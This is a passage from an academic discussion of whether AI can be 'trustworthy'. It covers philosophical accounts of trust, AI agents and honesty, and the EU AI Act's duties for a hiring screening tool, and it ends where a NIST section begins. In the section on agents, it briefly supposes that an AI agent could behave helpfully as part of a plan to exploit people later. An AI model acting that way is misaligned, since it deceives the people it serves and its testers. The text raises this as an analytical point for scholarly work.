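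Other objections come from everyday speech, in which people say they trust guide dogs and artificial limbs. Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, accepts that such cases, and the trust some people say they feel towards AI, leave the usual argument open to challenge, but still opposes applying trust to AI. The feeling is weak evidence in any case, because people can feel trust towards someone who doesn't deserve it, as Madoff's investors did.

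### Trust as justified prediction

The most direct reply to Ryan is to deny his second premise and accept the rational account of trust. Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes had examined the consequences of this view in *Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?* (2010). If trust is rational choice, calling a machine trustworthy is in principle no different from judging it reliable. If trust attributes motives to the trusted party, they concluded, trustworthiness does not straightforwardly apply to intelligent systems, or even to large socio-technical systems. A workable idea of trustworthy technology would therefore have to mean much less than what we mean when we call a person trustworthy.

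Later writers have tried to build a fuller account of trust on prediction. Zanotti and colleagues describe a proposal about medical AI by Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò, in which trust is reliance without monitoring. A physician at first relies on a system while updating her beliefs about how well it performs. She trusts it once she stops checking and simply uses it.

The employer in the screening case trusts its tool in this sense, since no recruiter looks at applications below the cut-off. The proposal describes the employer's attitude well, but that attitude gives the applicant little protection, because the recruiters stopped checking before anyone noticed the problem with career gaps. Ferrario and his colleagues distinguish simple trust from reflective trust, which adds a belief that the simple trust is justified, but the recruiters may well have held that belief too.

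The "computational reliabilism" of Juan Durán and co-authors sets conditions under which an algorithm's process is reliable enough to justify believing its output. On this account, individual outputs are trustworthy, rather than the system as a whole. Durán and Giorgia Pozzi's survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025) treats this approach and transparency as rival ways to establish that AI is reliable, then separately discusses what trust might add to reliance. The survey describes the dispute without denying any one premise, and the order of its discussion suggests that even well-established reliability does not settle whether a machine can be trustworthy.

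Computational reliabilism is useful to anyone who has to decide whether to act on a score. But Ryan would find little in it to disagree with, because he already accepts that people can have good grounds for relying on AI. He would only question the need to call this reliance "trust" as well.

### A separate kind of trust for AI

Zanotti and colleagues think that trustworthy AI should require more than reliability. They ask what the notion of trustworthy AI is for, rather than choosing a theory of trust and testing whether AI fits it, and they find their answer in the EU guidelines. Accuracy and resistance to attack fall under just one of the seven requirements, so they conclude that the purpose of the notion must be to demand more of AI than good performance.

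They illustrate this with software that detects skin cancer. In tests, such systems match dermatologists and often outperform them, but some do significantly worse on dark skin. The software may also be too opaque for anyone to reconstruct how it reached a diagnosis. A hospital that asked only about overall accuracy could miss both problems.

They therefore propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. Both start from reliability and give the truster a kind of guarantee when she is vulnerable. Trust in people also involves motives and moral obligations, while trust in AI also involves features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. The second premise of Ryan's argument is then true of trust between people but false of trust in AI.

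This avoids the category mistake, but the guarantee is harder to transfer. In their example, someone climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie could let go, but her moral obligation not to do so on purpose makes the risk acceptable. A fairness constraint in the screening tool has no such obligation behind it. It reassures the applicant only if the vendor built it properly and someone has checked that it still works, so the applicant seems to be trusting the vendor and the checker.

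Zanotti and colleagues consider the simpler option of keeping the word "reliance" for machines and adding ethical standards to it. They reject this partly because it might encourage designers to treat ethical problems as technical ones and so take responsibility away from people. Their own proposal carries the same risk, because a vendor can claim to have designed in "trustworthiness" as easily as "ethical reliability". They also say that reliance does not capture risk and vulnerability, but a climber who relies on a rope could die if it breaks.

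The other drawback is ambiguity. Readers of a policy document do not know that "trustworthy" has a special sense when it describes software, and they may carry over what they know about trustworthy people. Zanotti and colleagues regard this as largely a psychological problem and propose telling people clearly that they are dealing with a machine and what it can do. They also mention, as a fallback, that talk of trustworthy AI could be a metaphor. That would easily answer the charge that such talk is nonsense, but a metaphor is an awkward basis for a requirement that someone has to enforce.

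### Obligations that come from functions

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp seek a single account of trustworthiness that covers people and machines. They define it as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. The stronger the disposition, the more trustworthy the person or thing. Their account requires neither good will nor character. We often trust people while knowing little about their psychology, as long as they have whatever it takes to do the job.

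Hawley's commitment account also does without good will, and one could try to extend it to AI by treating a system's design as its commitments. Simion and Kelp think this fails. Suppose a diagnostic system is so badly designed that it cannot recognise ordinary tumours. It works as its designers intended, so it fulfils its "commitments", but it is clearly less trustworthy than a system that finds them. On Hawley's account, people can also be trustworthy by avoiding commitments. A self-driving car that rejected every destination would break no commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

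The obligations of AI come instead from its functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it should work, and a heart that beats at the wrong rate is malfunctioning. Some functions come from design. Others, which philosophers call etiological, come from a history of success. Hearts exist today because pumping blood benefited our ancestors. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) argue that AI systems are trustworthy to the extent that they are disposed to fulfil their functions in the way they were designed or selected to. This account rejects the second premise of Ryan's argument, because it doesn't require motives, and replaces the responsibility in the third premise with a weaker kind of obligation.

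Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks their account works for systems that diagnose cancer, whose function is to represent something correctly, but applies less easily to others. Carter's example is YouTube's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching. It might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and the account would still seem to count it as highly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, which they think is the right result.

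That reply is consistent and fits the three-place form of trust, but it means a tool can be trustworthy for a purpose that is unfair to applicants. Suppose the vendor built the screening tool to predict which applicants the employer would have hired in the past, and the employer used to reject people with career gaps. The tool would fulfil its function by giving those people low scores, and so would be trustworthy for that purpose. Etiological functions do not help much here. Hiring tools survive because employers keep buying them, so a history of success would reflect what employers want. An applicant needs the tool to judge her fairly, and the account must base that obligation on something other than what satisfies the customer.

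Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, objected that Kelp and Simion's account implies AI could betray us. Kelp and Simion deny that this clearly follows, but they do not find the idea absurd. They use Hawley's case of the colleague with the extra lunch to explain the difference between disappointment and betrayal in terms of two kinds of expectation. We may predict that something will happen, or expect it because a norm requires it. Since norms apply to AI through its functions, we can have the second kind of expectation about AI. They add that people say they trust their cars, and that a theory on which all these people are mistaken needs to explain why.

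However, a norm can apply to something without making it answerable. A heart that beats irregularly is not working as it should, but nobody resents it. The applicant's grievance goes beyond noticing that a device has malfunctioned, and it may be greater if the device worked as intended. Simion and Kelp explain well how a machine can be better or worse by a standard, but their account does not give her anyone to blame. Ryan's third premise was partly about blame.

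### AI agents

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks. The expert group had the same focus. In 2020 he regarded general AI as speculative. By 2026 many people use AI agents, which take on open-ended work, choose their own steps and act for long periods without supervision. Some developers also train them on written statements of values. The question is whether these changes make the third premise false.

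Giving a machine discretion weakens one part of the contrast with people. The political scientist Russell Hardin, whom Freiman quotes, held that trust always carries a risk that the other party will abuse its discretion. The screening tool has no discretion, since it only returns a score. If the vendor replaces it with an agent that decides which applicants to contact, what to ask them and which records to look up, the employer depends on the agent's choices in much the same way as on a recruiter's. Tavani's excuse for his robot chauffeur, that its program left it no alternative, is less convincing for an agent whose developers could not list in advance what it might do.

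Stated values are harder to assess. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, in which it hopes that Claude will be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". On Hawley's account, the applicant could treat this as a commitment by Anthropic, and distrust the company if she doubts that it will live up to it. It is less clear that the model has made its own commitment. Training may give an agent a strong tendency to act on the values in a document, which matters a great deal for safety, but Ryan would say that such a tendency amounts only to reliability. Good values also don't make an agent answerable, because it has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose.

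Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, examine this problem through honesty, which AI developers increasingly name as a goal. They define an honest act as one that gives another party objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. They argue that trusting someone is one way of treating them as a person, so honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons. They take no position on whether any AI could be one.

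They use this to compare what developers and researchers say they are building. Anthropic writes about Claude much as one would write about a person, so it can consistently call Claude honest, whether or not it should write that way. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions and has no agency. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues say a safety argument for such a system should rest on its reliability, because something without agency can be neither honest nor dishonest. OpenAI describes an agentic tool, which fits awkwardly between a person-like system and one without agency. The same point applies to trustworthiness, since a company that calls its product a mere tool when someone complains cannot consistently ask people to trust the product as they would a colleague.

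Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have the kind of obligations that Simion and Kelp's account requires. But they concede that if the account succeeds, honesty could apply to Bengio's system. So the dispute about premises is still open for agents.

Even if an agent were a suitable object of trust, people would still need to know what to trust it for. Honest conduct depends on a speaker's role. A lawyer in court may keep quiet about facts that would hurt her client, although the same silence might be dishonest between friends. AI systems have no settled role. People use them as friends, research assistants, therapists and legal advisers, sometimes within one conversation. If the hiring agent offers to answer an applicant's questions, she may take it for an adviser when it is acting as the employer's recruiter. An adviser should tell her that her career gap is likely to count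 against her, but a recruiter might have instructions not to. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that developers who train for honesty without specifying a role take a real risk, because a system can misread the purpose of a question when someone's life is at stake.

A good record is also harder to interpret when the system is an agent. In one of Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' examples, Melanie helps a man and speaks to him cooperatively so that she can later steal his money. Each helpful act, taken alone, gives him some reason to trust her, but her plan gives him reason not to. A calculator cannot behave well as part of a plan, but if an agent can pursue aims over a long period, its testers have to ask why it behaved well as well as how often. This is a question about motives, which the rational account had set aside. Someone who denies that agents are trustworthy in the full sense may therefore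 still need the kind of evidence that we look for in people.

Developers also retrain AI systems regularly, so it can be unclear whether the system someone trusted last month is the one she is dealing with now. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) proposes identifying systems by their trustworthiness. Each system has a profile, which is a set of "contracts" it must uphold, such as keeping accuracy above 90% or the false positive rate in every demographic group below 7.5%. It also has a level, which measures how well it upholds them. It remains the same system over time if its function, profile and level stay the same.

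Ferrario's simplest example has one contract, on accuracy. The level is 1 when accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 when it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. A fall from 95% to 91% leaves the level unchanged, but a fall to 85% lowers it to 0.5, and the original system no longer exists. In another example, two hospitals buy copies of a tool that detects bone fractures. One retrains its copy carefully and the other does not. After a while the hospitals are using different systems, even if the copies still share a name.

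Ferrario's criterion is helpful for thinking about assessments. If an auditor approved the screening tool in January and the vendor retrained it in March, the January report may describe a system that nobody uses any more. But the criterion has a strange consequence as an account of something people trust. We can hold a person to a promise because she is still the same person after she breaks it. On Ferrario's criterion, a system that drops to a lower level has been replaced by another one, so the system that someone trusted can never be the one that let them down. The vendor can, because it remains the same company through every update, and it, or at least its designers, wrote the contracts.

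### What would change in the guidelines

If Ryan's argument succeeds, most of the expert group's definition survives, because he disputes only the inclusion of the AI technology itself. He does not object to asking for trustworthy people and organisations. When he quotes the group's phrase "all actors and processes", he adds in brackets that these include the technology. That addition is fair, because the group did count the technology's properties.

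Song starts from the opposite side but reaches a definition close to the group's. On this account, AI belongs to a network that includes people and institutions, and we should trust the network if the members capable of good will are trustworthy and the technology is reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group of people unjustly even when everyone in it means well and everything in it works. This could easily happen in the screening case if the vendor is honest and the recruiters are conscientious, but the hiring records reflect decades of discrimination. So a definition based on assessing each part separately is not enough, and someone also has to examine how the whole network affects applicants.

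The seven requirements would need more rewriting, since the group worded them all as requirements for AI systems. Ryan wants to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", or drop the phrase, and to do more to make organisations trustworthy. "Reliable" would suit the requirement on technical robustness but not fairness or redress, and Zanotti and colleagues are right that reliability covers too little there. But the guidelines do not need one adjective for everything. They could require reliable systems, fair scores and explanations that applicants can understand, and say which duties belong to the developer and which to the deployer. A vendor could still advertise its test results, but it could apply the word "trustworthy" only to itself and would then have to defend its own conduct.

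Simion and Kelp complain that lists of requirements come with no explanation of why their items belong together, or why a list should include explainability and leave out transparency. The term "trustworthy AI" at least seems to provide an answer, which would be lost if the term were replaced with a list of duties. But a list of duties could have a better answer, that each item is something a developer or deployer owes to the people its system affects.

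If the argument fails, the frameworks can keep their wording but would still need to be more specific. On Simion and Kelp's account, a framework that calls a tool trustworthy has to specify the tool's function and whose purposes that function serves. On Zanotti and colleagues' account, somebody has to verify the ethical features that distinguish trustworthy AI from reliable AI. On either account, the applicant could ask the vendor for its evidence without first settling the philosophical question.

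Freiman largely accepts the case against the phrase but doubts that the renaming will happen. He warns that people who treat AI as trustworthy may hold the wrong party responsible, which is also Joanna Bryson's reason for insisting that companies answer for their products. But policymakers in the United States, China and the EU had already built policy around the phrase by 2022, and he thinks that correcting everyone who uses it would waste effort. He would rather have scholars study who distrusts AI and why, because distrust can reveal how power is shifting. His objection is tactical and denies none of Ryan's premises, but it leaves a misleading phrase in use.

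So far he has been right about the phrase. *The Ethics of Terminology* (Deroy, 2023) found it still common in official documents a year later and examined the legal, psychological and other reasons that might justify keeping it. Readers of those documents therefore have to check whether each use of "trustworthy" describes software that someone can test or an organisation that someone can hold to its promises.

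## The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed a law on artificial intelligence in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in spring 2024 as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the AI Act. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts its binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere had mostly produced. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages, and those that would protect the rejected applicant do not apply yet.

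### What became of the seven requirements

The Act's two main aims, set out in Article 1, are to promote "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" (2024 wording, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*) and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert group had the same two purposes, commerce and protection. Lawmakers amended the Act heavily in July 2026 but kept the word "trustworthy", which appears in the current text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

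The EU AI Act does not define "trustworthy", although Article 3 of the 2024 text contains 68 definitions. The closest thing to an explanation is in recital 27, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law without creating duties. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's page *Recital 27*, lawmakers recall the expert group's seven requirements and call them "non-binding ethical principles".

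Much of their content became binding anyway. High-risk systems must meet legal requirements on data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Societal and environmental well-being was carried into binding law the least, and the Act addresses it mainly through voluntary codes of conduct.

Like the guidelines, the Act sets requirements for systems. The larger change is that it makes the provider, here the vendor, responsible for each requirement and gives the deployer, here the employer, a shorter list of duties. The applicant is one of the "affected persons", a group the Act covers but does not define.

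### Why the screening tool counts as high-risk

The Act bans a few practices and imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems but few on most others. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. Point 4(a) of that annex covers recruitment and selection. The European Commission's *Employment* page explains that such systems are listed because they may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, and gives automated ranking tools as an example.

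The screening tool probably would not qualify for the exceptions in Article 6(3), which cover systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work. The European Commission discusses a job-matching tool that does not qualify because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. The screening tool has at least as much influence, since nobody reads the applications below the cut-off. Having a recruiter approve each rejection would not help. *Employment Spotlight*, published by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification.

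### What the vendor has to do before selling it

The vendor starts with risk management under Article 9, which requires it to identify the known and foreseeable risks that the tool poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce those risks, test the tool, and repeat the process for as long as the tool is in use. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment, but the vendor initially does because it runs the process.

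A vendor that never thought about career gaps could go through all this in good faith and miss them. The rules on data make that less likely, because they require the vendor to examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Comparing the scores of men and women would be an obvious check. Checking for bias by ethnic origin is harder, because data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnicity. The Act permits its use for this purpose under strict conditions, including that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough.

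In 2026 lawmakers extended this permission to deployers, so the employer may now use sensitive data to run its own check for bias. They added that the permission creates no obligation to run one.

The vendor must also prepare technical documentation describing how it designed, trained and tested the tool. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. The documentation has to be good enough for an authority to assess whether the tool complies, but the applicant has no right to read it.

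The vendor must also design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist deferring to it, and override its scores. The employer must then assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These requirements fit the case better than the expert group's three arrangements did, but they may still fall short, because recruiters will not override the score of an application they never open. An authority could argue that such oversight is ineffective, but the Act does not explicitly require a person to read every application.

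### Self-assessment and the CE mark

Before it sells the tool, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the requirements. For many dangerous products, EU law gives this work to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. Vendors of hiring tools assess the tools themselves. Under the second paragraph of Article 43, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III use "internal control", which involves no notified body. Those points include schools, jobs, access to essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Only point 1, biometrics, can require an outside assessor.

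Annex VI, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces, sets out three steps for internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its technical documentation to check that the system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The provider carries out all three steps itself, and the second is a review of documents, so if nobody originally tested for career gaps, the assessment may not reveal the omission.

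In recital 125, lawmakers explain that outside assessment should stay limited at first because professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while hiring and policing software poses different kinds of risk. This describes the certifiers fairly but is less convincing as an argument for self-assessment, because a software vendor may know just as little about discrimination. The Commission can require assessment by notified bodies later, after considering how well internal control protects people and whether enough assessors are available. In July 2026, biometric systems were still the only Annex III uses that involved notified bodies.

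Once it is satisfied with its own assessment, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, also found on toys and kettles. The Act defines the mark as one "by which a provider indicates" that its system conforms, so an employer who relies on it is trusting the vendor's promise rather than an official approval.

A vendor's signed declaration is still worth having because it is, in Katherine Hawley's terms, a definite public commitment, and a false one breaks the law. The expert group's self-assessment list included similar questions, but the answers were confidential and there was no penalty for a wrong one.

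The vendor must also register the tool in a mostly public EU database. That helps the applicant only if she already knows the tool's name, because private employers do not have to register which systems they use.

A "substantial modification" to the tool requires a new conformity assessment. But if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A vendor that retrains its tool every quarter on new hiring records might therefore never have to repeat the assessment, if it properly described the retraining in the first one.

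### After the sale

The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the tool works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Without this notice, the applicant might not know that software had scored her. Under Article 86 she could then ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The explanation would not include a statistical audit, but it would probably still be useful to her.

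The Act also requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, to assess in advance how a system will affect fundamental rights. A city council that bought the screening tool would have to make this assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

Outside scrutiny begins at this stage. Each member state appoints a market surveillance authority, which can demand the vendor's documentation, investigate the tool and order the vendor to correct or withdraw it. The vendor must report serious incidents, which include deaths, injuries and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as unlawful sex discrimination by the tool. Equality bodies can obtain the documentation through the authority, and the applicant can complain to it herself.

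If the vendor, or a company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose AI model on which the tool runs, the Commission's AI Office, rather than the national authority, supervises the vendor. The national authority would still supervise the employer, unless the employer belonged to the same group. So if the applicant complained about both the scores and the cut-off, each authority might handle only part of the complaint.

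A vendor or employer that breaks the main rules on high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The money goes to public budgets, and the applicant has to seek any compensation under other laws.

### The missing standards

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which gives engineers little guidance. Lawmakers left the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the Commission requests from European standards organisations. A vendor that follows a harmonised standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Standards are voluntary, but a vendor that doesn't follow them has to prove compliance another way, so most vendors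 will probably use them.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, to write the standards by spring 2025, but they missed that date. The first draft standard, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. In July 2026, EU lawmakers still described the standards as delayed.

The delay affects self-assessment differently depending on the system. If there are no harmonised standards or official substitutes for them, the provider of a biometric system must bring in a notified body, which is an outside assessor. The provider of a hiring tool still assesses itself, and has more discretion because it relies on its own reading of words like "appropriate".

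Even when the standards are finished, someone will have to decide how large a difference between men's and women's scores is tolerable. If a committee sets a figure, it makes a political choice in a technical document, but if it only prescribes a method for choosing one, the vendor makes that choice.

### What applies today

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the general application date given in KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German workplace safety and standardisation body. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The result is a new timetable, set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026.

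| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Governance, most penalties, rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, apart from the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, including hiring tools |
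| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, the vendor does not yet have to manage risks, assess conformity or use the CE mark under the Act. The employer has to support its recruiters' understanding of AI, but this duty is weaker than in the 2024 text, which required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development. Article 86 has formally taken effect, but it covers high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies hiring tools as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

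Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing to the late standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time. Without these, it would be hard to comply with the requirements or to complain about a violation. Lawmakers also wrote that the changes should not reduce the level of protection, but they do reduce it for anyone who applies for a job in the sixteen months between the old date and the new one.

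Under Article 111(2), the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market on the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act had a similar exemption. Lawmakers clarify in the European Union's Omnibus regulation that the exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, as long as the first copy was lawfully on the market before the starting date. If the vendor sells one copy of the screening tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new employers for years without a conformity assessment. A competitor that launches a tool a month later has to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but tools intended for private employers have no such deadline.

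This could also discourage repairs. If the vendor discovers the problem with career gaps in 2028 and has to redesign the tool to correct it, the redesign may bring the tool under the full set of duties, while leaving it alone would not. Discrimination law still gives the vendor's customers a reason to want the repair, but the AI Act would give the vendor a reason not to make it.

### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

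Even when the duties apply, it is unclear what they could achieve. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Commission wrongly equated trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. They wrote about the 2021 proposal and considered only AI in public institutions, so their argument applies better to a city council that screens applicants than to a private firm that does the same.

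They reconstruct the equation from a series of documents. The Commission's 2020 White Paper blamed a lack of trust for holding back the uptake of AI and promised an "ecosystem of trust", but did not yet mention acceptable risk. That idea was in the expert group's guidelines, which called for preventing "unacceptable harm" and for stopping when no ethically acceptable trade-off could be found. The proposed Act then applied it, banning practices whose risks were unacceptable and allowing high-risk systems whose remaining risks were acceptable. It also required a conformity assessment before sale, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". On this reading, passing the assessment means that a system's risks are acceptable, which makes it trustworthy.

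The adopted text supports the reading that the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Article 9 still requires that someone judge the risk acceptable, and recital 123 still gives trustworthiness as the reason for the conformity assessment. However, no official wrote this down as a definition, and a defender of the Act could reply that the CE mark indicates only conformity.

Laux and colleagues first object that the proposal left judgements about acceptable risk mostly to developers, on the assumption that they had the expertise. These judgements depend on values. If a tool saves recruiters thousands of hours but wrongly rejects a few dozen capable parents, no engineering test can determine whether that trade-off is fair. Laux and colleagues call the approach paternalistic and think it fits poorly with the guidelines, which also called for transparency and the participation of people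 outside the industry. The proposal did not even define a role for the people subject to an AI system's decisions. Lawmakers have since given them rights to complain and to receive an explanation, but no part in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

They also object to the timing. They argue that developers and institutions have to establish and maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability, so labelling a complex system trustworthy before it reaches the market is futile. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the Act also has rules on monitoring, incidents and modifications after the sale. For a hiring tool, though, most of the early warnings would have to come from the vendor itself.

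Third, they argue that the equation confuses deserving trust with getting it. Studies of risk find that people who trust the institutions managing a technology tend to find its risks acceptable, but it is unclear which causes which. If trust leads to acceptance, the Act will work only if people already trust it and those who enforce it. If acceptance leads to trust, trust will depend on how AI turns out in practice and on what the public thinks of it, and the public may weigh the risks quite differently from the experts. In either case, an expert's certificate would do little to create trust.

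### What the research on institutional trust found

To find out what creates trust, Laux and colleagues searched two research databases in April 2022 for work on AI, trust and the public sector. They found 541 separate papers and narrowed them to 71, of which 38 were mainly normative (about what ought to be the case) and 33 mainly empirical. They then concentrated on the 13 normative and nine empirical papers that sought to explain citizens' trust in institutions or in AI backed by institutions.

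The first group mostly favoured accountability to the public. It recommended impact assessments, checks for bias, rights to challenge decisions, a tribunal or ombudsman, and more participation by ordinary citizens. But most citizens cannot evaluate an AI system, as several of the papers acknowledge. They have to rely on intermediaries, who must then be trustworthy as well.

The nine empirical papers have mixed findings. In a study by Kennedy and colleagues, people forecasting repeat offending and geopolitical events gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from human experts. Transparency, which policymakers tend to recommend first, had little effect in that study. Yalcin and colleagues found that Americans trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, and were less willing to take a case to court if an algorithm would decide it. In one of Naomi Aoki's experiments, Japanese respondents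 trusted chatbots less with questions about parenting than with questions about sorting waste. In another, more respondents trusted an AI-assisted plan for nursing care when they were told that a human was still involved.

The strongest practical lesson is that if people are reassured by hearing that a human is in the loop, a company can reassure them with a human who doesn't change any decisions. The employer could truthfully announce that trained recruiters oversee the screening tool, and applicants might trust it more, even though recruiters still read none of the applications below the cut-off. The review also cites research in which people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. A label that raised trust in a biased tool would then make the bias harder to fight.

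Laux and colleagues themselves emphasise the limits of this evidence. Attitudes vary with the service and the country, and by their account no study in the empirical group had participants from the EU. One of the nine papers does report British research published in 2016, when the United Kingdom was still a member, but this exception barely weakens their point. The nine papers don't establish that the Act cannot produce trust, but they do show that in 2021 the Commission had very little basis for expecting that it would.

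They propose independent intermediaries as a remedy. They worry that notified bodies, which charge fees to the companies they assess, might be lenient to win repeat business. The adopted Act avoids this conflict of interest for the screening tool by not involving a notified body, rather than by providing the independent intermediary they propose.

### Two other ways to read the Act

Ho and Caals (2024) take a more favourable view of the Act in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*. They write about digital health, where patients and doctors often depend on systems they cannot inspect. They prefer a broad reading of trust, in which trusting and responding to trust are both part of how a society produces and shares knowledge. On a narrower reading, trust and trustworthiness are separate, and lawmakers can only hope that the two will coincide. Ho and Caals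 see the Act as an attempt to build an environment that connects one party's trust with the other's response to it.

This helps explain provisions that otherwise look like bureaucracy. Documentation, logs, registration and the CE mark give people who cannot examine the software signs of how a provider has behaved. These signs come close to the evidence Onora O'Neill asks for to help people place trust well, but they may not reach the person who needs them. In a hospital, a doctor can read the instructions for use and act for the patient. The recruiter who receives the screening tool's instructions acts for the employer, and nobody in the process acts for the applicant unless she complains.

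Like an audit, the environment may change whom she has to trust without solving her problem. She would be trusting a vendor's declaration, a committee that wrote a standard, and an authority that may lack the staff to check either. That is an improvement if the authority is competent and sometimes checks hiring tools. If it never does, the signs she relies on all come from the vendor.

A third approach starts from lawfulness, the component that the expert group had left aside. Smuha, Karen Yeung and others responded to the 2021 proposal in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, arguing that AI is legally trustworthy only if the law around it respects fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy. In their view, the proposal failed this test. It treated rights as one more kind of risk for providers to manage, although European law requires anyone who interferes with a right to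 show that the interference is necessary and proportionate. Its enforcement was also weak, and it gave affected people no way to complain.

In the screening case, a vendor that manages risk asks whether the harm to parents is small enough, while a court that protects a right asks whether the employer can justify treating them worse. The employer cannot justify it by showing that the harm is rare. The adopted Act includes the right to complain, the right to an explanation and, for some deployers, the impact assessment, which is part of what Smuha and her co-authors wanted. But it still relies mainly on providers judging their own risks.

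Their account is the most useful of the three to the applicant because it does not depend on how she feels about the tool. She may distrust the tool completely and still have a right to an explanation and a body that can enforce that right.

### What the Act offers the applicant

The Act uses the word "trustworthy" without defining it, and in practice the word covers systems that meet the legal requirements. Most of the duties fall on the vendor. The employer has fewer, but it must tell the applicant about the tool and explain its part in the decision, which are the duties she is most likely to notice.

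Before sale, the evidence consists of the vendor's own documentation and assessment, measured against harmonised standards once those exist. Authorities can test that evidence later, in response to an incident or a complaint, or on their own initiative.

When the tool fails, the vendor and the employer both answer to an authority, which can fine them and take the tool off the market. This is accountability in Mark Bovens's strict sense, and the 2019 guidelines included no comparable mechanism. Only the employer owes the applicant an explanation. None of these rules will help her before December 2027, and they may not help her afterwards if the vendor has the tool on sale by then and does not change its design.

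## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. Its main national text on trustworthy AI is a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write the framework, and the agency published it as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. More than 240 organisations from business, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*.

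The first half of the framework describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems, and the second describes four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) that an organisation carries out to give its systems those characteristics. NIST connects the two through risk, which combines how likely an event is with how much damage it would do. It expects organisations that manage their risks well to have more trustworthy systems.

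Suppose that the vendor and the employer in the hiring case are both American and have both decided to follow the framework.

### The seven characteristics

The characteristics of trustworthy AI come from the framework's third chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). Several of its definitions come from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2022.

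| Characteristic | NIST's explanation, shortened | Source of the definition |
|---|---|---|
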